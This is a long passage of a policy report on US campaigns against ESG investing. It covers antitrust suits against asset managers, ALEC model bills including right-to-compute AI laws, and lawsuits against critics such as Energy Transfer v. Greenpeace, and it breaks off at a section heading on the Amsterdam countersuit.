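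The states relied on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition, but exempts investors who hold shares passively. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024), the states argued that the managers had used their holdings collectively to reduce coal output, and that joining climate groups was substantial evidence of an agreement to do so.

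The states argued that concern about the climate does not excuse an illegal deal, and they did not need to show that the managers wanted higher coal profits. This makes the theory a serious threat to exclusion campaigns, which depend on investors and lenders openly acting together. When banks all sign the same pledge to stop lending to coal mines, a plaintiff can present the pledge as an agreement. There is no agreement if each bank decides to stop on its own.

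But the financial logic doesn't fully apply to index funds, because they also own utilities that buy coal and manufacturers that buy electricity. Higher coal prices cost the funds money on those holdings.

### The case so far

On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. According to MLex, a legal news service, the big three together owned roughly 24 to 34 percent of most of the nine large coal companies in the case. Kernodle found it plausible that such stakes gave them influence. Because members of the climate groups had to make commitments, he was not persuaded that the groups resembled ordinary trade associations. He also cited votes against coal company directors over inadequate disclosure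 of climate risk.

The states claimed that coal output fell and prices rose in certain markets between 2019 and 2022. Those years included the pandemic and a sharp rise in natural gas prices, so it will be difficult to prove how much of the effect was due to the managers. Kernodle warned that the states might not be able to prove that the managers had reduced output. According to ESG Today, he noted that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy and called the circumstantial evidence "a close call".

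Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, denying that it had done anything unlawful. It also accepted a set of "Passivity Commitments" for five years, covering the way its US funds vote and deal with companies. Under these, Vanguard:

- will vote and engage with companies solely to further investors' financial interests;
- will not urge any company to take a particular course to reduce carbon emissions;
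- will leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed code, and stay out of groups that require climate commitments;
- will not sell shares, or threaten to sell them, to make a company do something.

Some of these commitments changed little for Vanguard, which had never joined Climate Action 100+ and had left the asset managers' initiative years earlier. The last commitment matters most for exclusion campaigns because it extends beyond coal and climate. Until 2031, Vanguard, one of the world's largest shareholders, cannot threaten a company in any industry with divestment.

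BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the states' antitrust case. In March 2026 they asked for judgment on part of it, and in May they argued that the claims for electricity customers in Nebraska and Iowa depended on a causal chain through "multiple intervening markets", according to MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026). The politics of the case may change now that Texas voters have elected Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, as attorney general. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*, by Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026), reports that Johnson intends to review all of Ken Paxton's lawsuits and has signaled that he will not continue some of the more controversial ones. The other states could carry on even if Texas withdrew.

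### Pressure from Washington

The House Judiciary Committee, under Republican control, had been working on the same theory. In 2023 it subpoenaed climate investor groups including Ceres, a nonprofit that helped run Climate Action 100+, and then BlackRock and State Street. In a 2024 report, Almazora notes, the committee found that both managers had been wary of joining Climate Action 100+ because of antitrust and reputational concerns. That finding makes their later explanation for leaving more believable, but it also suggests that their commitment was shallow from the start.

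The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, applied pressure through a disclosure rule. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company can report its stake on a short form if it does not intend to influence control of the company. Otherwise it must file a longer form and disclose much more on a continuing basis. Losing the short form would be a serious burden for managers that are among the largest shareholders of most big American companies. In February 2025 the SEC tightened its reading of the rule, so that some pressure on environmental and social issues counted as trying to influence control. BlackRock and Vanguard responded by temporarily cutting back their meetings with companies, a more direct result of a single official act than most changes in this period.

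In October 2026 the SEC ended a yearlong investigation of the 2021 shareholder revolt at ExxonMobil, in which a hedge fund with support from Climate Action 100+ replaced three directors. The SEC charged none of the big three, but said that belonging to a group that promotes dissident directors could make it harder for an investor to qualify for the short form.

Banks came under a separate federal policy. On August 7, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". It told federal regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the danger that a customer's bad name will harm the bank, when they supervise banks. It also told them to look for banks that had refused customers because of the customers' political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavored for political reasons. In October two regulators, the Office of the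 Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule to bar their examiners from penalizing banks over reputation risk or pressing them to drop lawful but politically unpopular customers. In December the OCC reported preliminarily that the nine largest national banks had restricted service to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including coal mining, oil and gas exploration, and tobacco.

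A delegitimization campaign tries to create reputation risk, so the policy removes one respectable reason for a bank to give in. Under the order, a bank may still refuse to lend to a coal company after assessing the risks of that individual customer. The order came too late to explain why American banks left their alliance, but it gives them a reason not to rejoin one.

### Lending before and after the pledges

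Studies of lending best support the view that banks mainly changed their language. Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments*, studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together, from 2015 to 2022. The 59 banking groups in their sample accounted for nearly 40 percent of such lending worldwide. They matched each loan to the emissions of the borrower's industry and country, then compared banks that had signed any of three voluntary climate commitments with banks that had signed none. On average, both groups shifted away from high-emission industries, and the commitments made no difference that held up under further tests.

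The Japan Times (2024) reported a similar result for European members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. They had cut lending to the sectors they targeted, such as oil and gas, by 20 percent since 2018, but banks outside the alliance had cut it just as much. One of the researchers, Parinitha Sastry of Columbia Business School, objected that a net-zero bank should not "act exactly like the non-net-zero bank".

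If joining an alliance did not reduce a bank's fossil fuel lending, there is little reason to expect leaving one increased it. Neither study tests this directly, since both cover only banks that joined. Hale and colleagues also could not see whether a bank had moved its loans from dirtier to cleaner companies within the same industry.

Lending to oil and gas companies later rose, reaching a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024, according to Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*. But the big American banks were still in the alliance for almost all of that year. The article attributes the increase mainly to business conditions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had raised energy prices and made oil and gas more profitable, and European banks that cut their fossil fuel lending sharply had lost the business to other banks and private lenders. Higher interest rates after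 2022 probably also favored oil and gas, because wind and solar projects must borrow most of their lifetime costs at the start. The state laws may have made it easier for banks to pursue this profitable lending openly, but nothing in the lending figures suggests that the laws made it profitable.

### How asset managers voted

Shareholder voting changed much more. BlackRock votes on behalf of most of its clients, and its support for environmental and social proposals at company meetings fell in every season after 2021, as ESG Dive reports. The table shows those figures alongside the political pressure at the time.

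| Voting season ending in June | Proposals BlackRock supported | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 40% | Texas passes its energy-boycott law |
| 2022 | About 21% | Texas law in force, but no state list yet |
| 2023 | 7% | Four states publish lists |
| 2024 | 4% | House subpoenas |
| 2025 | Under 2% (7 of 358) | Antitrust suit; new SEC guidance |

The largest percentage-point drop in BlackRock's support came before any state had published a list. Net Zero Investor's *World’s four largest asset managers backing fewer environmental resolutions* reported an analysis by the campaign group ShareAction, which found an even steeper drop at energy companies, from 72 percent of environmental resolutions in 2021 to 16 percent in 2022. BlackRock could expect the lists because the Texas law already existed. But the proposals were also changing, because in November 2021 the SEC had made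 it harder for companies to keep them off the ballot. More came to a vote, including more demanding ones.

In calendar year 2025, BlackRock supported 3 of 352 proposals on climate, nature and companies' effects on people, according to Morrison (2026), in *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report*. BlackRock attributes this to the quality of the proposals. It mostly withheld support because it thought that the company was already managing the risk or that the proposal was too prescriptive. It still supported about a fifth of shareholder proposals on corporate governance, so it had not begun siding with management on everything.

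Weak proposals cannot fully explain the decline in support. Morningstar's *Big U.S. Fund Companies Retreat on Support for ESG Proxy Votes* examined how 35 large managers voted from 2021 to 2023 on environmental and social resolutions that had won at least 40 percent of independent shareholders' votes, a threshold that should exclude most badly designed ones. It found that many big American firms, not just the index fund giants, had reduced their support even for these resolutions. Lindsey Stewart, a Morningstar researcher, said in Financial Planning's *Big three money managers cut support for climate proposals* that politics had played "at least some role", but agreed that many of the proposals deserved to fail.

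Part of BlackRock's climate work has moved to where it attracts less attention. Clients can now choose a separate program that votes with decarbonization in mind, which covers $208 billion of shares held by index funds, according to BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight*. Clients with another $923 billion have chosen to direct their own votes. BlackRock's headline voting record leaves out both groups. Investors who want climate voting can still get it, which supports the idea that the work has continued more quietly. But it is still a retreat from what campaigners wanted, which was for BlackRock to vote all its shares that way by default.

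### What pension laws did to companies

The studies of lending and voting cannot separate the effects of the state laws from those of everything else that happened after 2021. Sun, Zhang and Zhang (2026) come closer in *Anti-ESG Policy Spillovers*. They studied 30 laws in 16 states that restrict how public pension funds may use ESG considerations, a different instrument from the restricted lists. The laws took effect at different times, and the affected pension funds owned more of some companies than others, so the researchers could compare more exposed companies with less exposed ones before and after each law. A national event such as an election or a rise in oil prices should affect both groups. The researchers also excluded companies based in the states that passed the laws, where local politics might have influenced management directly.

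Across 2,605 companies from 2018 to 2023, greater exposure to anti-ESG laws led to lower ESG scores. The affected pension funds sold shares in companies with high ESG scores within three quarters of a law's passage, and shareholders submitted fewer environmental and social proposals to exposed companies. The laws therefore changed behavior, including in states that had not passed them.

The effect was small, at 2.5 to 3 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a company in the middle of the rankings down by about one percentile. It was concentrated among companies based in Republican-leaning states, while the scores of those in Democratic-leaning states hardly changed. Managers who had little enthusiasm for ESG to begin with may have cut back most readily. The scores come from the ratings firm MSCI, which assesses how companies manage their risks, so a lower score does not necessarily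 mean that a company polluted more.

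## Model-bill networks, from energy boycotts to AI

Kentucky's energy-boycott law, like the one in Texas, forbids boycotts of fossil fuel companies that do "not commit or pledge" to exceed environmental standards. The two legislatures probably did not write that unusual condition independently, since it also appears in a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a largely conservative association of state legislators and businesses. ALEC now also offers model bills on AI, including one that would make it harder for a state to limit large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models.

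### From Israel to oil

The energy bill grew out of laws that made public contractors pledge not to boycott Israel. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, the think tank that had promoted the Texas energy law, adapted the idea to fossil fuels. The New Republic called the resulting model bill the foundation's "brainchild".

ALEC's energy task force received that model, the Energy Discrimination Elimination Act, on July 29, 2021, after Texas had passed its own law. Jason Isaac of the Texas foundation promoted it as a chance to "push back against woke financial institutions". The task force endorsed it unanimously on December 3. ALEC appears to have removed the text from its website later that month and did not answer when The New Republic asked why. A copy remains on ALEC Exposed, a site run by the organization's critics.

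Most of the model matches the Texas law, apart from some blanks for each state to fill in.

| Clause | ALEC's model | Texas law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a boycott | Refusing to deal, ending business, or "any action that is intended to penalize" | The same |
| What excuses it | An "ordinary business purpose" | The same |
| Firm that does not answer within 60 days | Presumed to be boycotting | The same |
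| Smallest contract that needs a pledge | Blank | $100,000 |
| Deadline for selling shares | Blank | Half within 180 days of notice, the rest within 360 |
| Conflict with fiduciary duty | Optional exception | Exception included |

The model even calls the official in charge the "comptroller", as Texas does, although in many states the job would fall to a treasurer.

Oklahoma, Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia passed similar bills in 2022. By that December, five states had adopted bills patterned on ALEC's boycott models and ten more had considered them, according to Webber, Berger and Young's *The Liability Trap*. The bills varied widely in how closely they followed the models. West Virginia, for example, wrote its own excuse for banks, which was broader than the one in the models, and did not apply its law to pension funds.

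Copying a bill saves a legislature work, but it also spreads the bill's mistakes. In 2026 Judge Albright found the "any action" clause in the Texas definition overbroad, a weakness inherited by every state that had adopted the definition.

ALEC also produced a model pension bill in 2022 that fits badly with the boycott bill. The pension model lets trustees consider only "pecuniary" factors, meaning those that materially affect an investment's risk or return. Yet Louisiana's treasurer defended pulling money from BlackRock by saying he would not fund a company that takes jobs from Louisianans. Webber and colleagues, who oppose both models, point out that protecting local jobs is a social goal that the pension model forbids. The Oklahoma Supreme Court later raised the same contradiction when it objected to a pension law with a "dual purpose".

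### Who does what

ALEC has more than 2,000 legislators as members and accepts money from businesses, foundations and individuals, according to Morabito (2026), in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, its guide to AI legislation. A model bill usually passes through four steps:

1. A member or an outside group brings a draft to one of ALEC's task forces.
2. Legislators and private-sector members of the task force vote on it.
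3. A board of 23 state legislators decides whether ALEC should promote it.
4. Legislators fill in the blanks and introduce the bill at home.

Other groups help draft the bills and get them passed. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group that campaigns against ALEC, obtained notes from a workshop at ALEC's December 2022 meeting. Andy Puzder, a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had helped draft all three of ALEC's anti-ESG models. Heritage's lobbying arm had ten regional lobbyists and offered legislators expert briefings, witnesses for hearings and help with newspaper articles.

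The Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes most climate policy, also drafted and circulated model bills. In *States’ Legislative Pushback Against ESG Has Been Slow* (2026), Karnick reported a colleague's view that Heartland had been a serious contributor to that year's bills, but counted only three full victories so far.

The State Financial Officers Foundation urged the state treasurers and comptrollers it works with to support the bills and to use their own powers against financial firms, according to *2023 Statehouse Report* (Gibson and Sawyer, 2023). The treasurers of Oklahoma and Wyoming, Todd Russ and Curt Meier, are both members. The foundation evidently can't command its members, since Meier testified against an anti-ESG bill in 2025, warning that much of his staff and all of the state's money managers would "walk out the door".

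Little is known about who paid for this work. The treasurers' foundation does not have to name its donors, and most remain unknown. The Center for Media and Democracy reports that the Texas Public Policy Foundation received more than $8.9 million from Charles Koch's foundation and two related funds between 2004 and 2022, an average of just under $500,000 a year. The center also reports money from Exxon Mobil, Chevron and the coal company Peabody. The think tank therefore had backers with fossil fuel interests, but the center does not tie any of their money to the boycott bill.

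West Virginia offers better evidence of an industry writing its own bill. In February 2021, the president of the state's coal association and representatives of three coal companies asked the legislator Zack Maynard for a law against charging a company more for loans or insurance because of its fossil fuel holdings. Fifteen days later, the association sent him a draft. Maynard introduced an almost identical bill in March, but it did not pass. This happened before ALEC's model bill existed, so a local industry with good contacts did not need a national network.

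Much of what the public knows about these groups comes from their opponents. The Center for Media and Democracy calls ALEC a "pay-to-play operation", and Gibson and Sawyer work for Pleiades Strategy, a consultancy that wants investors to take climate risk seriously. The opponents' documents are more useful than their descriptions of the groups, because anyone can compare a model bill with a statute, and the coal association's emails came from a public records request. A shared donor or a speech at the same conference is weaker evidence, because people who already agree also give to the same causes and attend the same meetings.

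ALEC presents its work as ordinary federalism, in which one state tries a policy and others copy what works. Its guide offers the models to "any state legislator, business leader, or concerned citizen". Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year and have few staff, so members depend on outsiders for drafts. Ted Boettner, a researcher who has criticized the West Virginia coal industry's influence, told The New Republic that drafting by lobbyists is "a feature of the system, not a bug". Federalism and short staffing are good reasons to share drafts but weaker reasons to let companies vote on them in private, since voters may not learn who approved a bill before it reached their legislature.

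### The bankers object

ALEC's next boycott bill, the Eliminate Economic Boycotts Act, went further and would have denied state contracts to companies that let "social, political, or ideological interests" limit their business with fossil fuel, logging, mining or agriculture companies. The text included the instruction "insert additional industries if needed", so a state could have protected almost any industry by adding it to the list. Officials could have used a company's advertising, letters to clients or membership in a coalition as evidence against it.

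Two task forces approved the bill in December 2022. In January 2023 ALEC's board rejected it under pressure from the American Bankers Association and sent it back for more review. The Domestic Energy Producers Alliance, a coalition of 39 oil and gas interests, wrote to the board asking it to reconsider and to "eschew ESG ideology", according to the Center for Media and Democracy, which had a copy of the letter. The alliance's own website, however, had a section on its commitment to ESG.

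Both sides of that dispute were businesses. Oil producers wanted to make it costly for a bank to refuse them, and banks wanted to keep choosing their customers. Gibson and Sawyer found business lobbyists opposing anti-ESG bills in at least 17 states in 2023. A lobbyist for Arizona's bankers called one such bill "probably the most anti-free market bill" of the session. In Wyoming in 2025, lobbyists for oil, gas and mining joined the banks in opposing a bill meant to help their own industries.

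The board's vote had a limited effect. Heritage was already promoting nearly identical bills, and a legislator does not need ALEC's approval to introduce one. States passed more anti-boycott laws in 2023 than in any other year.

### How many bills passed

Pleiades counts only measures against ESG and usually publishes its count in midyear. Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, also counts laws that support ESG and some on other subjects, such as limits on diversity programs. The table uses Gibson and Sawyer's figures for 2023, the 2024 count reported by S&P Global, and figures from *2025 Statehouse Report* (Gibson, Sawyer and Siegel, 2025). It also includes annual totals from Ballotpedia (2025) and from Ballotpedia's *States enact 14 ESG-related bills in 2026* (2026).

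| Year | Anti-ESG measures introduced (Pleiades) | Passed (Pleiades) | ESG laws for and against (Ballotpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 13 |
| 2022 | – | – | 17 |
| 2023 | 165 | 22 bills, 6 resolutions | 45 |
| 2024 | 95, plus 55 carried over | 6 | 34 |
| 2025 | 106 | 11 | 27 |
| 2026 | – | – | 14 |

The law firm Morgan Lewis counted 39 anti-ESG bills filed by the end of 2022, nine of which had passed, according to Kerber's *Factbox-Industry targets of U.S. Republicans’ anti-ESG efforts*.

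Most of the bills failed, even in states that Republicans controlled. In 2026 legislators introduced 174 ESG bills of both kinds. At the time of Ballotpedia's count, they had enacted 14, and 72 were still pending. Some of the bills that passed changed little. Missouri legislators amended a 2025 bill on police pensions so that it prohibited only ESG investing that would override fiduciary duties, and retirement officials said this would not change what they did.

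The decline since 2023 does not necessarily mean the campaign is losing. By mid-2025, 18 states had anti-ESG laws on pensions and 14 had them on government contracts, so fewer friendly states were left to persuade. Advocates also moved on to other model bills. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, wrote one that exposes banks and insurers to lawsuits for turning away customers over their views or industry. Gibson and colleagues counted 46 versions of it in 21 states in 2024 and 2025.

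In 2026 five states passed laws on proxy advisers. By the end of June, federal judges had temporarily blocked two of them, in Kansas and Indiana, according to Ballotpedia's *Special session recap* (2026). Both judges thought the laws probably violated free speech rights, as a Texas judge had concluded about a similar law the year before.

### The right to compute

ALEC's main model bill on AI also began as one state's law. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a right-to-compute law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). State Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it with help from the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes ALEC's bill as essentially identical to Montana's law.

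Some of the same organizations worked on both campaigns. Gibson and Sawyer found that most of the groups behind the anti-ESG bills were affiliated with the State Policy Network, an alliance of conservative and libertarian think tanks. The network also published *Right to Compute Explained*, a guide by Barkley and Chinault, two advocates of the AI bills. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group that Charles and David Koch founded, recommends ALEC's model bill. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, testified for New Hampshire's version. But a different ALEC task force handles technology, and Barkley and Chinault credit Montana's law to Zolnikov and the Frontier Institute without mentioning any AI company.

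ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* allows government to restrict the private use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include almost anything that stores or processes information, from a laptop to a data center. This test applies to restrictions in state laws, city ordinances, permits and agency rules.

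The wording comes from strict scrutiny, the test US courts apply to certain laws, such as those that restrict speech because of its content. Normally, a business that challenges an economic regulation has to show that the regulation is irrational, and rarely succeeds. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to justify the rule. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, ALEC's policy director wrote that the bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government".

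### What it would do to a limit on training

California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training to decide which models needed safety measures. Barkley and Chinault cite the bill as a step toward treating computing as something that needs permission. A state agency requiring a permit for any training run above that threshold would be an example.

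The permit rule would plainly be a restriction on computational resources, so the agency would have to name a compelling interest, which the model bill defines as one "of the highest order in protecting the public". The bill lists four examples: risk policies for AI-run infrastructure, fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centers, such as constant noise. Catastrophic accidents are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The preamble mentions technology leaders' warnings of high risks to public health and safety. A court would probably accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest.

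Necessity would be harder to prove, because nobody can demonstrate before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. The agency would have to rely on forecasts, and ALEC says the law should make agencies focus on "tangible, proven threats".

The agency would also have to show that nothing milder would work. A developer could propose tests before release, better security, or liability for any harm. The agency might reply that those measures come too late if someone steals a model during training or if the model causes harm before release. That is a serious argument for some dangers, but a weaker one for misuse by the public, which testing before release might prevent.

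Finally, a computing threshold is only a rough measure of danger. It would cover a huge weather-forecasting model and miss a small one trained to design toxins. The agency could narrow the rule by exempting specialized models. A duty to report large training runs or publish a safety plan would restrict developers less than a ban or a cap, and would stand a better chance.

The test would bind the legislature itself much less. A right-to-compute act is an ordinary statute, and a later legislature can repeal it, make an exception to it, or declare that a new limit on training satisfies the test. The act also protects computing only for "lawful purposes", so a statute that made unlicensed training illegal might remove the protection. Montana's legislature presented its act as an expression of rights already in the state constitution, but courts decide what the constitution means. In practice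 the law would mainly restrain cities, counties and agencies, much as the tobacco industry's preemption laws restrained city councils.

New Hampshire legislators proposed something stronger in 2025, a constitutional amendment that would have bound future legislatures as well. The state House killed it.

The model right-to-compute bill would not affect federal limits on training because, under its terms, it does not override federal law. Unlike energy-boycott laws, which punish private refusals, right-to-compute laws restrict only government, so the bill would not stop a bank, insurer or landlord from refusing to deal with an AI company.

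### Montana's safety provisions

Montana's law contains one safety requirement, which was weakened before the law passed. The original bill covered infrastructure, such as a power plant, that an AI system wholly or partly controls. It required the operator to be able to switch off the AI's control and return the facility to people within a reasonable time, and to review and test a backup plan every year.

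The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as enacted, instead requires a "risk management policy" that considers a recognized standard. The operator may write the policy after putting the system to use, and the act sets no penalty for not writing one. It also exempts technology that answers questions or generates content in ordinary language, as long as its terms of use prohibit unlawful content. A chatbot used at a power plant might therefore be exempt.

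In one change that favored regulators, the final act broadened the original bill's definition of a compelling interest from public health or safety to any interest of the highest order in protecting the public.

None of these provisions applies to training an AI model, because the duty falls on whoever uses AI to run the infrastructure. ALEC's model bill drops the duty and keeps risk policies for infrastructure only as an example of something a state may require. The bill is therefore less like Montana's law than R Street suggests. Barkley and Chinault argue that the leading proposals pair a broad freedom with safeguards, which is true of Montana's law and Ohio's pending bill but not of ALEC's model bill.

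### New Hampshire and the 2026 toolkit

New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. House Bill 1124 won a 15 to 0 committee vote and passed the House on March 11, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* (2025). ALEC and its lobbying arm supported the bill, and Representative Keith Ammon had an AI tool give spoken testimony to the committee. The Senate took up the bill on May 14, but it ended in interim study and so did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

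A committee of the Ohio House approved a similar bill, and legislators in South Carolina introduced one. South Dakota also considered the idea, and Idaho's version failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. The headline overstated the trend, since Montana was still the only state with such a law in early 2026.

ALEC's 2026 toolkit contains seven model policies, including the right to compute. The package is not purely deregulatory, since two of the policies would create or extend criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes. Another would set up a state AI office that could temporarily exempt companies from regulations while they test products. The toolkit also includes a bill that would bar special taxes on the computing power used to train or run AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, announced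 in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it had drafted this bill and that ALEC's legislators and private members had voted to adopt it. A state that passed it could not use a special tax to discourage large training runs unless the legislature first changed the law.

ALEC is trying to restrain a growing volume of legislation. According to its toolkit, state legislators introduced about 130 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and well over 1,000 in 2025. About 118 of the 2025 bills became law. Many dealt with narrow subjects such as deepfakes, which ALEC itself wants states to regulate.

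## Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

Unlike a model bill, a company's lawsuit against a critic doesn't need a legislature's approval. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered three Greenpeace organizations to pay about $667 million to Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company. One of the three had joined more than 500 other groups in signing a letter that asked banks to pause their financing of an oil pipeline, the kind of request that exclusion campaigns depend on.

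### What litigation costs a critic who wins

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. If a nonprofit with an annual budget of $1 million spends $500,000 defending itself through a trial, it has used up half its budget for the year even if it wins. The same sum is trivial for a large oil company.

A lawsuit meant to wear a critic down is called a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". The label depends on the plaintiff's motive, so the two sides rarely agree on whether a particular case is a SLAPP.

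Before a trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath, so an advocacy group may have to reveal its donors, its plans and its messages to confidential sources. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and people who aren't being sued can receive one. A lawyer in a US lawsuit can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it, but needs a lawyer to do so. Congress can also issue subpoenas, and the House Judiciary Committee has used them against climate investor groups.

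Litigation also takes up staff time. Greenpeace International, which coordinates the Greenpeace network from the Netherlands, later sued Energy Transfer there. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interlocutory judgment of 3 June 2026* (2026), the organization said its US legal costs had forced it to freeze hiring in the Netherlands and that its managers spent much of their time on the litigation. Energy Transfer replied that it could not verify the effect on the group's work. The judges accepted, for the purposes of a preliminary ruling, that Greenpeace International had moved employees from their normal work to its defense.

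Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end such cases early. Under California's 1992 law, a defendant first shows that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then produce enough evidence to show that it could win. The judge does not have to decide the plaintiff's motive. Demands for documents normally stop until the judge rules. If the plaintiff fails, the judge dismisses the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

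Most states now have an anti-SLAPP law, but North Dakota and the federal government do not, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* notes. Where these laws exist, a claim backed by reasonable evidence still survives, even if the plaintiff wants to hurt the critic. The laws mainly address claims, so they do little for someone who is subpoenaed in other people's lawsuit.

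### Philip Morris against ABC

On February 28, 1994, *Day One*, a news program on the US television network ABC, reported that tobacco companies added nicotine to cigarettes to keep smokers hooked. The accusation threatened the industry because the US Food and Drug Administration had said three days earlier that it might regulate cigarettes as drugs. In March Philip Morris sued ABC for libel in Virginia, demanding $10 billion. R.J. Reynolds sued too.

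The dispute was partly about wording. Cigarette makers turned tobacco stems and scraps into sheets, a process that removed nicotine and then put much of it back. ABC had called this "spiking", which suggested that the companies added extra nicotine from outside, and Philip Morris denied that they did.

ABC settled in August 1995. It apologized on air for reporting that the companies added significant amounts of nicotine from outside sources, and it agreed to pay their legal fees, which press reports put at about $15 million. It paid no damages and stood by its broader point that the companies controlled nicotine levels. The program's reporter and producer refused to sign the settlement. Three weeks earlier Disney had agreed to buy ABC's parent company, and many journalists suspected that the owners wanted to settle a $10 billion claim before the sale. That is plausible but unproven, and ABC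 had made an error that a jury might have punished.

Philip Morris settled its libel suit against ABC before trial, and the settlement left viewers with the impression that ABC's whole report was wrong. In November 1995, CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former research chief at Brown & Williamson. Nobody had sued CBS, but its lawyers feared a suit for encouraging Wigand to break a confidentiality agreement. CBS broadcast the interview the following February, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published much of what he said.

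### R.J. Reynolds and the Joe Camel study

Paul Fischer, a family doctor at the Medical College of Georgia, was in a much weaker position than a television network. In 1991 he and his colleagues published a study in which 229 children aged three to six matched logos with products. The six-year-olds recognized Joe Camel, the cartoon character in R.J. Reynolds's advertising, about as well as Mickey Mouse, and about 91 percent of them matched him with a picture of a cigarette.

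When a California lawyer was suing Reynolds over the Joe Camel campaign, the company subpoenaed Fischer's research records for its defense, although he was neither a party nor a witness. It asked for his data and for the names and telephone numbers of the children in his study, whose families he had promised confidentiality.

A Georgia judge at first sided with Fischer. Reynolds then sought his records under the state's public records law, which covered the college because it was public, and the college did not support Fischer. He eventually had to hand over the records with the children's names removed, and he left the college for private practice.

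Reynolds had a fair reason to examine a study that its opponents were citing, since anyone accused on the basis of research should be able to check it, but it did not need to know who the children were. Despite the subpoena, Reynolds ended the Joe Camel campaign in 1997 and settled the California case.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

The Dakota Access Pipeline runs nearly 2,000 kilometers from North Dakota to Illinois. It crosses the Missouri River less than a kilometer from the reservation of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which feared for its water supply and for burial grounds. Large protests near the crossing in 2016 and 2017 were sometimes violent.

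Energy Transfer first sued in federal court in August 2017, after it had finished the pipeline. The defendants included three Greenpeace organizations and BankTrack, the Dutch group that had organized the letter to the banks. The company sued under a racketeering law, written to fight organized crime, that lets a successful plaintiff collect three times its losses. It alleged that the groups had invented stories to attract donations, including claims that the pipeline crossed tribal treaty land and desecrated sacred sites. It also alleged that their demands that banks "sever ties" with it had raised its financing costs.

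The company's chief executive told CNBC that "everybody's afraid of these environmental groups" and that they were "going to pay for this". Greenpeace treats such remarks as evidence of a SLAPP, but an executive who believed activists had lied about his company might have said the same thing.

A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2019. A week later Energy Transfer sued again in North Dakota state court, mostly over the same events but under state law. It asked for $300 million, plus punitive damages of up to twice the jury's award. Its claims included defamation, trespass, nuisance, conspiracy and interference with its business relations.

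The company also sought evidence from people it was not suing. It subpoenaed Unicorn Riot, a nonprofit media group that had filmed the protests, for its footage and documents. The Minnesota Supreme Court refused to make the group release its newsgathering material, but said a judge could order the group to list in detail what it was withholding. By its own count, Unicorn Riot had raised $43,237 from 1,093 donations toward its legal costs.

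The trial began in February 2025 in Morton County, where the protests had taken place, and lasted more than three weeks. The jury found Greenpeace USA liable on every count and the other two organizations liable on some, according to PBS. Greenpeace USA owed $404 million of the total, and the other two owed about $131 million each. The National Sea Grant Law Center reports that most of the damages were for defamation. Greenpeace had warned that a large award could bankrupt it, according to Fortune (2025).

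In October 2025 Judge James Gion cut the total to $345 million, and in February 2026 he made the judgment final. Greenpeace International's share is about $64.4 million. According to the Amsterdam District Court's summary, it was held liable for taking part in the campaign to persuade financiers to withdraw and for promoting demonstrations in which people broke the law. The first ground matters most for exclusion campaigns, because it means a group can owe a large sum for persuading banks to withdraw.

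Greenpeace asked for a new trial in another county. It argued that many Morton County residents had bad memories of the protests and depended financially on the energy industry, and that people in the area had received mailings critical of the protests before the trial. Gion refused on November 2, 2026. He noted that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and left Greenpeace's claims of legal error to the appeal court, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace will appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Energy Transfer has said it will also appeal because it considers the jury's original award lawful and just, according to The Independent.

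### The countersuit in Amsterdam

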